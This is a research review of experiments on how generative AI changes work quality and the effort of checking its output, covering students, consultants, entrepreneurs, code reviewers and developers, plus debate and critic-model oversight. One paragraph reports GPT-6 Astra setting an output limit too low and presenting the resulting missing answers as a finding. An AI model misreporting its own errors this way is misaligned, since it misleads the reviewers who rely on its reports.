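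Stronger students said they had intended to work with the chatbot. One student normally began by thinking a little, writing down some ideas and developing the most promising ones. But the chatbot produced a complete answer at once, and students described "information overload". Many copied most of the answer, and one called the result "basically, 99% ChatGPT".

The chat logs show that integrating the output could take considerable work. One strong student, who earned an 8 on both answers, sent ten follow-up messages, many of them about paragraph length, headings and academic tone, and kept reminding the chatbot of limits it had not followed. Another strong student asked a single general question and fell from 8 to 3. Across the AI group, students who sent more prompts tended to earn better grades (correlation 0.27), but stronger and weaker students did not differ significantly in the number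 or length of their prompts.

The interviews make overload plausible, but the researchers did not measure cognitive load. They interviewed only students who had used AI, so they can't compare these students with strong students who answered the same question alone. In a survey, all participants rated their effort on a five-point scale, averaging 3.8 in the AI group and 3.6 in the control group. This difference could easily be due to chance. Each average combines weaker and stronger students, so opposite effects on them could have canceled out.

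### Other reasons why grades might converge

Copying could explain the convergence without overload. If the chatbot's typical answer deserves about a 5.5, copying it will move weaker students up toward that grade and stronger students down.

The stronger students may have had other reasons to copy. The instructions encouraged them to use the chatbot, and one of them feared looking bad if everyone else used it. They also had little to gain from extra work, since participants received a flat fee of about €19 and those in the top fifth had a one-in-ten chance of winning another €53. A student who decided that a better answer wasn't worth the effort would resemble the worker in the model of rational over-delegation, who delegates even when it lowers quality.

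The chatbot also lacked information that the students had. The researchers stopped participants from pasting in the video transcript because they wanted to imitate an exam with a case too long for the models of 2023. A student who asked a general question about teamwork therefore got a general answer, and had to type in the details of the case to get a better one. This problem came from missing information rather than an unclear goal, and it would shrink if students could give the whole case to a current model.

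Bergenholtz and colleagues expect the burden of judging long answers to remain as models improve, and perhaps to grow as they produce more good material. Their experiment can't test this prediction. It also can't show whether AI made people take longer, because everyone had 22 minutes. The researchers suggest that without a tight deadline, the advantage may shift to stronger students, who would have time to use what they know.

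The experiment by Bergenholtz and colleagues had no well-defined task for comparison. To argue that the open-ended question caused the pattern, they rely on earlier experiments in which AI helped both weaker and stronger performers with work that Bergenholtz's team considers well-defined. They also cite METR's trial, in which AI slowed software developers down.

### Writing tasks that needed little checking

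*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment that the economists Noy and Zhang ran in January and February 2023. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each wrote two pieces typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. For the second piece, a randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

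The control group took an average of 27 minutes over the second piece, and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less. Experienced professionals who graded the work without knowing who had used AI rated the ChatGPT group's work 18 percent higher in quality. People in that group who had done poorly on the first piece improved their grades and saved time, while those who had done well kept their grades and saved about ten minutes.

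In Noy and Zhang's experiment, a third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first output unedited, while 53 percent said they had edited it. Those who edited were active for an average of only 3.3 minutes after pasting in a large block of text. The researchers measured this activity from snapshots taken every minute, which could miss silent reading. Participants who edited longer did not get better grades, and people who used ChatGPT scored no higher than its raw output did.

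As in Denmark, the chatbot made people's results more alike. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 in the control group and 0.14 in the ChatGPT group. Unlike in Denmark, strong writers could use the raw output without losing quality. People could save time by copying it, and editing it didn't seem to raise their grades.

These tasks were well-defined in that a short prompt could contain everything the writer needed to know. Noy and Zhang point out that real work often has vaguer objectives. However, there was no settled test for a good press release or a tactful email, and the correlation between graders' scores for the same piece was only 0.44. The output was easy to check because the tasks did not require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Noy and Zhang expect fact-checking to reduce the time savings in real jobs. In a follow-up survey, about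 a third of those who did not use ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful there, mostly because it lacked such specific knowledge.

Some participants had to spend exactly 15 minutes on each piece. In that part of the experiment, which was closer to the Danish exam, ChatGPT raised grades by about a third of a standard deviation, but the result was not statistically significant.

### Consultants with a persuasive wrong answer

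*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They worked without AI, with GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

About half of the consultants worked on a new shoe, answering up to 18 questions on topics from initial ideas to marketing. Those with AI completed 12.2 percent more questions and worked about 25 percent faster, and graders scored their answers about 32 percent higher. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that scores rose by 31 percent among consultants who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier task and by 11 percent among those in the top half. These figures compare the same people on two tasks, so regression to the mean probably exaggerates the difference between the halves. Unlike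 the strong students in Denmark, the consultants in the top half improved.

The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the correct answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without substantial human guidance.

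| Brand case | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants with AI finished sooner and were wrong more often. Those who had received the introduction to prompting were the fastest and least accurate, although the difference in accuracy between them and the other AI users could be due to chance. The shorter times suggest that AI users did less of the analysis themselves, but the recorded times don't separate time spent checking from time spent writing. To check GPT-4's recommendation properly, a consultant had to compare the spreadsheet with the interview notes, which was most of the original task.

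The graders did not know which recommendation was correct, and they rated AI-assisted arguments as more coherent even when the recommendation was wrong, so a manager who read only the finished memo would have had less reason to suspect a mistake.

Bergenholtz and colleagues treat the 18 shoe questions as well-defined. The questions specified what to produce, but some had no definite test of success. One, for example, asked for at least ten ideas for a shoe for an underserved market or sport. The brand case had a correct answer, and AI made people less likely to find it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues sorted the tasks by what GPT-4 could do, which explains these results better than how well-defined the tasks were.

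Newer AI systems are much more capable than the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used in these experiments, and might well find the clue in the interview notes. The brand case still shows what can happen when people rely on a system for a task it can't do, but the error rates from it don't describe current systems.

### Business advice that owners had to act on

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya an AI assistant running on GPT-4 for open-ended business problems, and measured its effects on revenues and profits. The five-month experiment included 640 entrepreneurs, who ran businesses such as farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés, according to Columbia Business School.

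On average, the assistant did not improve performance. But owners whose businesses had been doing well gained just over 15 percent, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse. This is the reverse of the result in Denmark, where AI helped the weaker students and may have made no difference to the stronger ones. Running a business is at least as ill-defined as an exam question about teamwork, so the lack of a clear goal or procedure can't by itself determine who benefits.

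The researchers disagree about what caused the gap in Kenya. Bergenholtz and colleagues, describing the chat logs, say that stronger owners asked narrow questions they could act on, while weaker owners asked vague or unanswerable ones. Otis and colleagues find that the owners differed in which suggestions they selected and how they carried them out, and conclude that neither the questions nor the advice explains the gap.

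According to that conclusion, the hard part is evaluating and integrating the advice. A chatbot might suggest lower prices, more advertising and a new product. Each is sensible for some businesses, and the owner has to know which would suit theirs. In the Danish exam, a weak student could copy a list of general suggestions and earn a 5 without choosing among them, but a shop owner who cuts prices when margins are already thin loses money.

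The time available may also matter. The owners had months to try suggestions and see the results, whereas the students had 22 minutes. This fits Bergenholtz and colleagues' expectation that stronger performers benefit more when they aren't rushed. But the two experiments also differ in their participants, tasks and measures of success, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of time. The profit figures also don't show how much effort the owners put into judging the advice.

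### Multiple-choice exams and essays

According to Bergenholtz and colleagues, Choi and Schwarcz (2024) found that GPT-4 improved scores on multiple-choice questions in a legal exam but not on a more complex essay. Dell'Acqua and colleagues add that the weakest law students benefited greatly from AI, while the scores of stronger students declined.

This contrast fits the view that AI helps more with well-defined tasks, since a multiple-choice question has a definite right answer listed among the options. But an essay also takes longer to write and may require harder reasoning, and GPT-4 may have been better at multiple-choice questions for reasons unrelated to the effort of checking. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the clarity of the success criterion.

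*Students' Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* describes two groups of students in a graduate course on time series, the analysis of data collected over time. Each group had access to AI for one of its two midterm exams. Access was associated with better scores only when students were adequately prepared. If students could just copy correct answers from the AI system, preparation should have mattered less. Even when the correct answer is listed among the options, a student still has to be able to recognize it.

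### When the work feels easier but the argument is weaker

Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, measured cognitive load during an open-ended research task. They asked 91 university students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen and make a recommendation about their use. One group used Google and the other used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5.

Students who used ChatGPT reported significantly lower cognitive load but gave weaker reasons for their recommendations. Bergenholtz and colleagues note that all three kinds of load were lower, including germane load, which is the effort of building understanding. So the students may have found the task easier partly because they did less of the thinking that a good argument requires.

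This result agrees with the weaker Danish students' reports of relief but shows no sign of overload. It doesn't rule out overload among the strongest students, because an average can hide opposite effects. The students using Google also had to judge and combine material from several websites, so the comparison doesn't show how much load ChatGPT would add for someone who would otherwise use neither tool.

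### An architectural design task

More recently, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared workload in *Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design*. In spring 2024, they asked 36 students to sketch a concept for a research laboratory near their campus in Massachusetts. The building's site and purpose were fixed, but most aspects of a good design were open. The students came from various disciplines, so the researchers first gave them a short course in architectural concepts.

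Each student made a first sketch without outside help. To revise it, half the students generated images with DALL-E 3, and the other half looked for ideas among real projects on the website ArchDaily. Both groups had to decide which images were relevant and work them into an existing design. Eight judges scored the sketches, and the students rated their workload after each phase.

The researchers found no significant overall difference in the quality of the designs or in reported workload. With only 18 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate difference. Because both groups had outside images to evaluate, the experiment can't show how much work the images added.

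Novices who used AI produced better revisions than novices who searched ArchDaily. This resembles the benefit to weaker students in Denmark, but Xiao and colleagues advise caution because the subgroups were small and the judges' ratings were unreliable. Some kinds of repeated, specific prompting were also associated with a lower workload, but the association was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Students' general confidence in their creativity declined with AI relative to the ArchDaily group, although their confidence about the task itself did not differ significantly.

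These experiments give little support to the idea that AI makes open-ended work more demanding on average. Stadler and colleagues measured a lower load, Xiao and colleagues detected no difference in workload, and Bergenholtz and colleagues, who asked a single question about effort, found no clear change. None of them measured the effort of checking separately, and it could have risen while the effort of finding or producing material fell.

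### Giving people more structure for the same task

To test whether an unclear task makes checking harder, researchers would need to vary only how clearly they specify the task. Anand and Idan (2026) came fairly close in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*. They gave 179 students at Texas A&M University at least three hours a day for three days to learn as much as possible about large language models. Some students could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while others could use textbooks, articles, videos and anything else except language models.

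Within the ChatGPT group, the researchers randomly gave some novices a map of the essential topics and a recommended order for studying them. Others had the same assignment without a map. The map made part of the procedure explicit, but everyone still had to study the same subject and take an exam at the end.

ChatGPT raised average exam scores, but the gains varied widely. Neither university grades nor prior knowledge predicted who benefited. The students who gained most had rated themselves as good at working with AI, a skill that Anand and Idan define as including filtering and verifying its output. Results varied less among novices with the map than among novices without it, which suggests that a clearer procedure can make the benefits of AI more even.

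The map also showed students which topics were important, so it supplied knowledge as well as structure. The students who had it may have asked better questions, recognized gaps in the answers or studied the right material. Anand and Idan mainly measured exam performance, dropout and which resources students preferred, none of which shows how much effort it took to check ChatGPT's answers.

None of these experiments compared the effort of checking AI output on clear and unclear versions of the same task. Researchers could adapt the Danish exam to do this by giving every student the same AI-written answer to the teamwork question, containing several planted false statements about the company, and asking them to correct and improve it. A randomly chosen half would also see the grading criteria. Students would have no time limit, and the researchers could record how long each one spent, how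 hard the work felt, how many of the false statements they found and how much the answer improved.

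## Experiments on tools and procedures meant to make checking easier

Researchers have tried to make AI output easier to check by asking reviewers questions about it, explaining how the AI system reached its answer, having an expert check it first, and giving reviewers criticism written by another AI system. These aids can reduce the effort of checking or raise the detection rate, but they can also do neither and just make people more confident. If the teamwork advice came with a green "verified" badge, the manager might trust it more and finish checking sooner, but still miss the same false claims.

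Most of these experiments use either questions with known answers or open-ended work with planted errors, so their results apply mainly to checking for errors and much less to judging whether an output serves its purpose.

### Questions about the AI system's plan

Some programs make people answer a question about an AI system's output before they can accept it. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function, an idea they borrowed from safety routines such as checklists in medicine and aviation. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing functions reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, but people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

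Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to plans. Many AI systems now list their planned steps before starting a long task. Six steps take less time to read than a 650-word essay, so reading the plan should be a quick way to check whether the system has understood the request, although people may accept a plausible plan as readily as a plausible essay.

In the experiment, 214 people worked through five writing tasks, such as finding the main themes in reviews of an app and tidying up the minutes of a city council meeting. GPT-4o had already written a plan and a draft for each task. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered a prompt if their group had one, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it.

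One group had to say what the AI system had assumed in at least one step of its plan. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both prompts, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance without adding to cognitive load, but the evidence for reduced overreliance is weaker than this suggests. People who listed assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who answered the "what if" prompt accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups is statistically significant. The difference between listing assumptions and having no prompt is not, so it remains unclear whether either prompt is better than none.

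A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, reverses the rankings in the raw results. In this analysis, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high for people who listed assumptions as for people with no prompt. People also did better on the flawed tasks, whereas in the raw results they did worse. This may be because the analysis predicted inaccurate feedback rather than accurate feedback. If so, the assumptions prompt did beat having no prompt. Otherwise, the two analyses contradict each other.

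Participants rated their workload on a version of the NASA-TLX, and the four groups' ratings did not differ significantly. The prompts didn't make the work feel noticeably harder or easier.

Participants rated the combination of both prompts as the most helpful, although it did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with any other group. A designer who asked users which prompt they liked would probably have chosen the combination.

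In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant didn't know how to start checking a draft. The assumptions prompt led this person to return to the plan, where one step seemed to rely on information missing from the source material. A similar prompt could help the manager notice that the teamwork advice assumes everyone is on the same pay scheme. However, GPT-4o also wrote the assumptions participants could choose from. They could add their own, but someone who only picks from the list is unlikely to find an assumption that GPT-4o left out.

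Although the tasks were open-ended, the scoring used fixed answers. Participants got credit for finding the planted error or for recognizing that there wasn't one. One of the error-free drafts was a persuasive essay, so a reader who rejected it as unpersuasive could have been marked wrong.

### Thinking before the AI system answers

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) moved some of the thinking to an earlier stage instead of adding a step to the review. They asked 398 people to write at least 200 words about the four-day workweek, using summaries of four sources. The participants then judged eight short AI-written passages about the same sources, without AI help. Half were sound, and the others misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support.

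During the writing task, one group had no AI and another had an ordinary chatbot from the start. A third group began with a chatbot that would coach them but not write for them. They got the ordinary chatbot only after their draft stated a position and gave at least one argument for it, which Su and colleagues call "Engage-to-Unlock". A fourth group also began with the coaching chatbot, but each person got the ordinary one after the same delay as someone in the third group, regardless of how much they had written.

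| Ordinary chatbot during writing | Writing time | Time judging passages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no AI at all) | 22.6 min | 21.0 min | 43.6 min |
| From the start | 23.3 min | 22.2 min | 45.5 min |
| After a copied delay | 27.6 min | 20.3 min | 47.9 min |
| After stating a position and an argument | 28.0 min | 17.4 min | 45.4 min |

People who had to think first spent almost five minutes less judging the passages than people who had the ordinary chatbot from the start. But they had already spent almost five minutes longer writing, so they saved no time overall. They also reported putting more effort into the writing task.

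They did not find significantly more errors. Across all four groups, participants noticed 779 of the 1,592 flawed passages they saw, or about half. When people in the Engage-to-Unlock group noticed a flaw, they correctly said whether the problem lay in the evidence or the reasoning 90 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the ordinary chatbot group. But when the flawed passages people missed are included, the difference between these two groups could be due to chance.

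Su and colleagues suggest that people who had the chatbot from the start put off the work of understanding the sources and had to do it later. The essays fit this explanation. On average, 47 percent of the words in the ordinary chatbot group's essays matched text the chatbot had written, compared with 27 percent in the Engage-to-Unlock group.

People who had already spent longer writing may also have hurried through the second task. The results from the group with a copied delay count against this, since its members wrote for just as long but took about three minutes more to judge the passages. However, that comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers recruited this group separately instead of assigning people to it at random, and a faulty timer kept 14 of its 94 members from getting the ordinary chatbot as scheduled.

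Time saved on checking could add up if what people learn at the start helps them with many later reviews. A manager who worked out what better teamwork would mean before asking for advice might judge the next ten proposals faster. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because participants judged the passages right after writing and every passage was either sound or flawed. They also judged other AI-written text, not the essays they had just produced with AI.

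### Explanations of the AI system's answer

An explanation can show a reviewer where to look for an error, but it can also make a wrong answer sound reasonable. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced overreliance only when they were much easier to check than the maze was to solve. Feigh describes a study in which seeing an AI system's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones. If this is common, explanations help least on hard tasks, where reviewers most need help.

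In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) compared three amounts of explanation. They asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine real changes to a public collection of Python programs, and GPT-4o recommended a decision on each. Participants saw three changes with only the recommendation, three with a list of reasons added, and three with both a list of reasons and detailed explanations attached to the relevant lines of code.

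| What the reviewer saw | Trust in the system, out of 5 | Agreement with the AI | Average time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89% | 148 seconds |
| Recommendation, reasons and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 77% | 166 seconds |

People trusted the system most when it gave detailed explanations, but agreed with it most when it gave only the list of reasons. After correction for multiple comparisons, only two differences are statistically significant: compared with no explanation, detailed explanations produced more trust and the list of reasons produced more agreement. Explanations did not measurably reduce the time people needed, since the differences in time could easily be due to chance.

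All nine recommendations matched what the project had actually decided, so the rise in agreement from 67 to 89 percent also raised measured accuracy. A reviewer who accepted all nine without reading any code would have scored 100 percent. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether explanations help people catch errors, because they included no wrong recommendations. An error in the program that assigned code changes to conditions also made some combinations more common than others, so some of the differences between conditions may come from the changes themselves.

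The reviewers' comments suggest that detailed explanations encouraged some people to question the AI system. Every comment that disagreed with the system's reasoning, or was unsure about it, came from a review with a detailed explanation. One reviewer found the argument plausible but thought the recommendation contradicted it, and accepted a change that the system had advised rejecting. The study counted this as a mistake, but the reviewer was comparing the conclusion with the reasons for it.

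Many participants probably didn't read the full explanations. The list of reasons averaged 320 words and the detailed explanations another 473. Reading both at an ordinary pace takes over three minutes, longer than participants spent on the whole review. The detailed explanations were also easy to skip, because they appeared only when a participant moved the mouse over highlighted code.

Accepting or rejecting a code change is partly a matter of opinion. Participants most often cited maintainability, including how easy the code was to read, and programmers can reasonably disagree about that. The researchers used the project's decision as the correct answer, but maintainers sometimes reject sound code for other reasons, such as already having something similar.

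### Checking by an expert before release

If many people will use the same AI output, one expert can check it for all of them. *Verified, not generated* studies this arrangement in a first-year economics course at a British university. If the "judgement burden" falls hardest on weaker students, checking the material in advance should help them most.

In 2024/25, the lecturer for the second half of the course used Google's NotebookLM, which works from documents that the user uploads, to produce weekly podcasts, answers to common questions and study guides. A teaching assistant whom the students knew compared everything with the course materials and revised or regenerated the parts that were vague or didn't match. Students received these study aids with the label "AI-generated and academically verified". The first half of the course had no such aids, and neither half had any the year before.

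The study compares how marks in the two halves changed between the two years. Each half counted for 50 marks in the final exam, and each year had 85 students.

| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark, first half (no AI materials in either year) | 35.87 | 34.26 | −1.61 |
| Average mark, second half (AI materials in 2024/25) | 34.12 | 34.85 | +0.73 |
| Students below 30 marks, first half | 6 | 16 | +10 |
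| Students below 30 marks, second half | 20 | 9 | −11 |

The average mark rose in the half with AI materials and fell in the other half, and the two changes differ by 2.34 marks. Most of that difference comes from the fall, so the materials may have protected students from a general decline more than they raised marks.

About three quarters of the average gain came from the weakest students, those in the bottom fifth of marks, and almost none came from the top three fifths. The share of students below 30 marks, which corresponds to the grade that many British employers ask for, was 24.7 percentage points lower than it would have been if both halves had changed in the same way. When the analysis leaves out the lowest-scoring students from the earlier year, this result holds, but the gain in the average mark shrinks and may no longer be statistically significant.

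These results don't show that the checking caused the gain, because no students received the same materials unchecked. Weaker students might have benefited from the podcasts and practice questions even without the checking. Students may also have spent more of their revision time on the half with new materials, which would raise marks there and lower them in the other half. The two years also involved different students, so the comparison is valid only if marks in both halves would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

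Producing and checking each week's materials took about half an hour, or two and a half hours over five weeks, and most of that time went on checking. That is less than two minutes of staff time per student. If 70 students had each checked the materials for ten minutes a week, it would have taken almost 12 hours a week in total. However, the staff time is one teaching assistant's own estimate, and nobody measured how many errors the assistant missed.

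Students' comments suggest that the label also affected how they read. One said she had been half-listening for mistakes until she saw it, and then "relaxed and actually learned". Another said it made him more critical, because he could ask deeper questions instead of wondering whether the material was right. A label can reassure students in this way even if the checking behind it is poor. *Verified, not generated* warns that it could keep reassuring them after there is more material than time to check it.

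The teaching assistant's job was well defined because the slides and readings determined what was correct. An outside expert could likewise check part of the teamwork advice by confirming that a cited study exists and that the arithmetic is right. But the expert couldn't decide in advance whether a group bonus suits a particular company, so each manager who received the advice would still have to evaluate it.

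### Critiques and debates

A reviewer who can't judge a whole answer may still be able to judge a specific objection to it. Suppose a second AI system points out that the study cited in the teamwork advice covered factory workers, not salespeople. The manager can confirm this in a few minutes, but might never have thought to check it otherwise.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of this kind for AI-written code. The model caught more bugs than human contractors hired to review the same kind of code, and evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases involving naturally occurring errors. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Someone still had to check each critique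 as well as the code.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person who knows less than they do picks the winner. Each side is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge only has to follow the argument. Michael and colleagues tested this with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read in full. They were right 84 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 percent after questioning a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. The debates were 68 percent as long as the conversations with one expert.

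Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges who couldn't see the story reached 88 percent accuracy with a debate and 60 percent without help. Much of this gain could come from the information the debaters quoted, since the judges otherwise knew almost nothing about the story. A manager who can already read the full teamwork advice would have less to gain from such quotes.

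In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues tested debate on a topic about which people already had strong opinions. Participants judged factual claims about COVID-19 after reading either a debate between two AI systems or the arguments of a single AI adviser. Debate improved accuracy by 10 percent overall compared with the single adviser. The improvement was larger for people with mainstream beliefs (15.2 percent) than for skeptics (4.7 percent), so debate helped least with the people whose existing beliefs were most likely to mislead them.

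Gao and colleagues also gave human judges written criticism from an AI system in their code-review experiment. The experiment included no wrong recommendations, however, so its accuracy figures aren't comparable with those from the debate experiments, in which one side always argued for a wrong answer.

The researchers knew the correct answer to every debate question. Two AI systems could also debate whether the company should introduce a group bonus, and the manager might find that useful, especially if one raised an objection the other had left out. But nobody could score the manager's decision on the day, and the better debater might win without being right. The manager would also have two sets of claims to check instead of one.

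### Whether a model can judge in the person's place

The simplest way to reduce human checking would be to have an AI system do it, but earlier results were mixed. In GDPval, an automated grader agreed with human experts almost as often as the experts agreed with each other, while an AI judge of clinical notes was barely better than chance at detecting omissions.

The research group Epoch AI has compared AI work with the standard it expects of its own employees. It gave six models 11 tasks based on its real work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a rubric listing what a good result should do.

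*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October, the best two models met 65 percent of the rubric items on average. These models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones that called for judgment. Hong and colleagues stress that a 65 percent score still means a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from an employee, and a person still has to find and fix each mistake.

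GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output length limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the other models could do. Someone who read only the report might have found it interesting. To discover the mistake, a reviewer had to ask why so many answers were missing and look at how the experiment was set up.

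Hong and colleagues say that evaluating AI on ill-defined tasks takes more work than most standard benchmarks, but they don't say how many hours. They report that the burden fell for basic charts. Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first try, so they dropped that task from the evaluation and now partly automate it in their daily work.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, again grading by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, so a high score on such an index is a poor reason to stop checking a model's work.

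AI judges also tend to favor their own output, which is a serious problem when a model checks its own work. If a model wrote a weak report partly because it can't distinguish a good one from a bad one, asking it to review the report is unlikely to help. A different model might do better, but it could have the same preferences and miss the same flaws. Even a fair judge would need to be given a standard. The employee standard in these tests was Epoch's own, and other organizations might grade the same work more or less generously. Similarly, what counts as good advice for the manager who asks about teamwork depends on one organization's needs.

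AI judges are more useful when the question is narrow. Su and colleagues used one to decide when a writer had stated a position and given an argument for it, after which the writer could use the ordinary chatbot. On 30 essays that people had already labeled, the judge scored 91.5 percent on a measure that counts both missed elements and false alarms. It only had to recognize whether a position and an argument were present, without assessing the argument's quality.

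## Field studies of developers reviewing AI-written code

Software teams keep unusually good records of checking because they log every change to a program, who reviewed it and when. Code is a mixed case, between the price table and the teamwork advice. Tests can show within minutes whether new code gives the expected results. But the program's maintainers also want code that is easy to read and change, suits the program's design and follows the project's conventions, and tests can't fully check for these qualities.

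### What automated tests leave open

METR (2026) measured this gap with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI system gets credit for a problem if its code passes the benchmark's tests. METR asked four maintainers, who help decide what code three of these projects accept, to review 296 AI-written changes as they would any pull request. Most of the changes had passed the tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each change.

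The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. METR measured this strictness by showing them human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these, so the decision is partly a matter of opinion. Most of the disagreement was about finishing touches, since they rated the human-written changes as 90 percent of the way to acceptable on average.

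Some of the rejected AI code was wordy or ignored the project's standards. Other changes broke another part of the program or didn't solve the original problem, so passing the tests didn't guarantee that code was correct. Test failures were more reliable than passes. METR had maintainers review attempts at 27 problems that had failed the tests, and they found a valid solution to only one of the problems.

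The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, and the AI systems could not respond to feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. A maintainer could also ask for revisions, but would then have to review the code again.

### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR experiment in which developers took 19 percent longer with AI. The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects with high standards, and had worked on them for an average of five years. They listed real tasks they wanted to do and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether AI was allowed for each task.

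The developers completed 246 tasks, which took an average of two hours each. When they could use AI, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant.

| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Prediction by economists | 39% shorter |
| Prediction by machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Developers' prediction | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterward | 20% shorter |
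| Measured | 19% longer |

The true slowdown could plausibly be between 2 and 39 percent. The developers were good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they were wrong about whether AI would help, and months of using it barely changed their minds.

Becker and colleagues labeled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. In the 44 AI-assisted tasks with usable recordings, developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4 percent waiting for the AI system to respond. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, about 11 of the 119 minutes go to review and cleanup and about 5 to waiting.

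The 9 percent probably understates the verification burden, because testing and debugging were labeled separately even when the code came from AI. The 22 percent that Mozannar and colleagues found also includes time spent thinking about suggestions.

Developers spent some of this effort on code they didn't use. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI system's outputs. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and solved it without AI. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56 percent said they often had to make major changes to it.

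Some of the developers' requirements were known only to them. One explained that a certain line had to stay because of an odd compatibility issue with older versions, which the AI system had no information about. Like the teamwork advice, this kind of requirement is open, because the developer can recognize a violation when reading the code but hasn't written down a rule that others could use to check for it.

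Becker and colleagues list this unwritten knowledge as one of five likely causes of the slowdown. The others are the developers' overoptimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the projects' size and complexity, and the AI systems' unreliability. Developers were slowed more on the kinds of task they knew best, where they had less to gain from help. The researchers warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could save a lot of time.

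### Later measurements of speed

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools. The ten developers who returned from the first experiment took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4 percent less time, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Either result could be due to chance, since both ranges include no change.

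METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The experiment therefore missed some of the work AI helps with most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

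It had also become harder for developers to say how long each task took, because they often started an AI agent on one and worked on another while they waited. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

The developers do seem to have had some idea of which tasks AI would speed up more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

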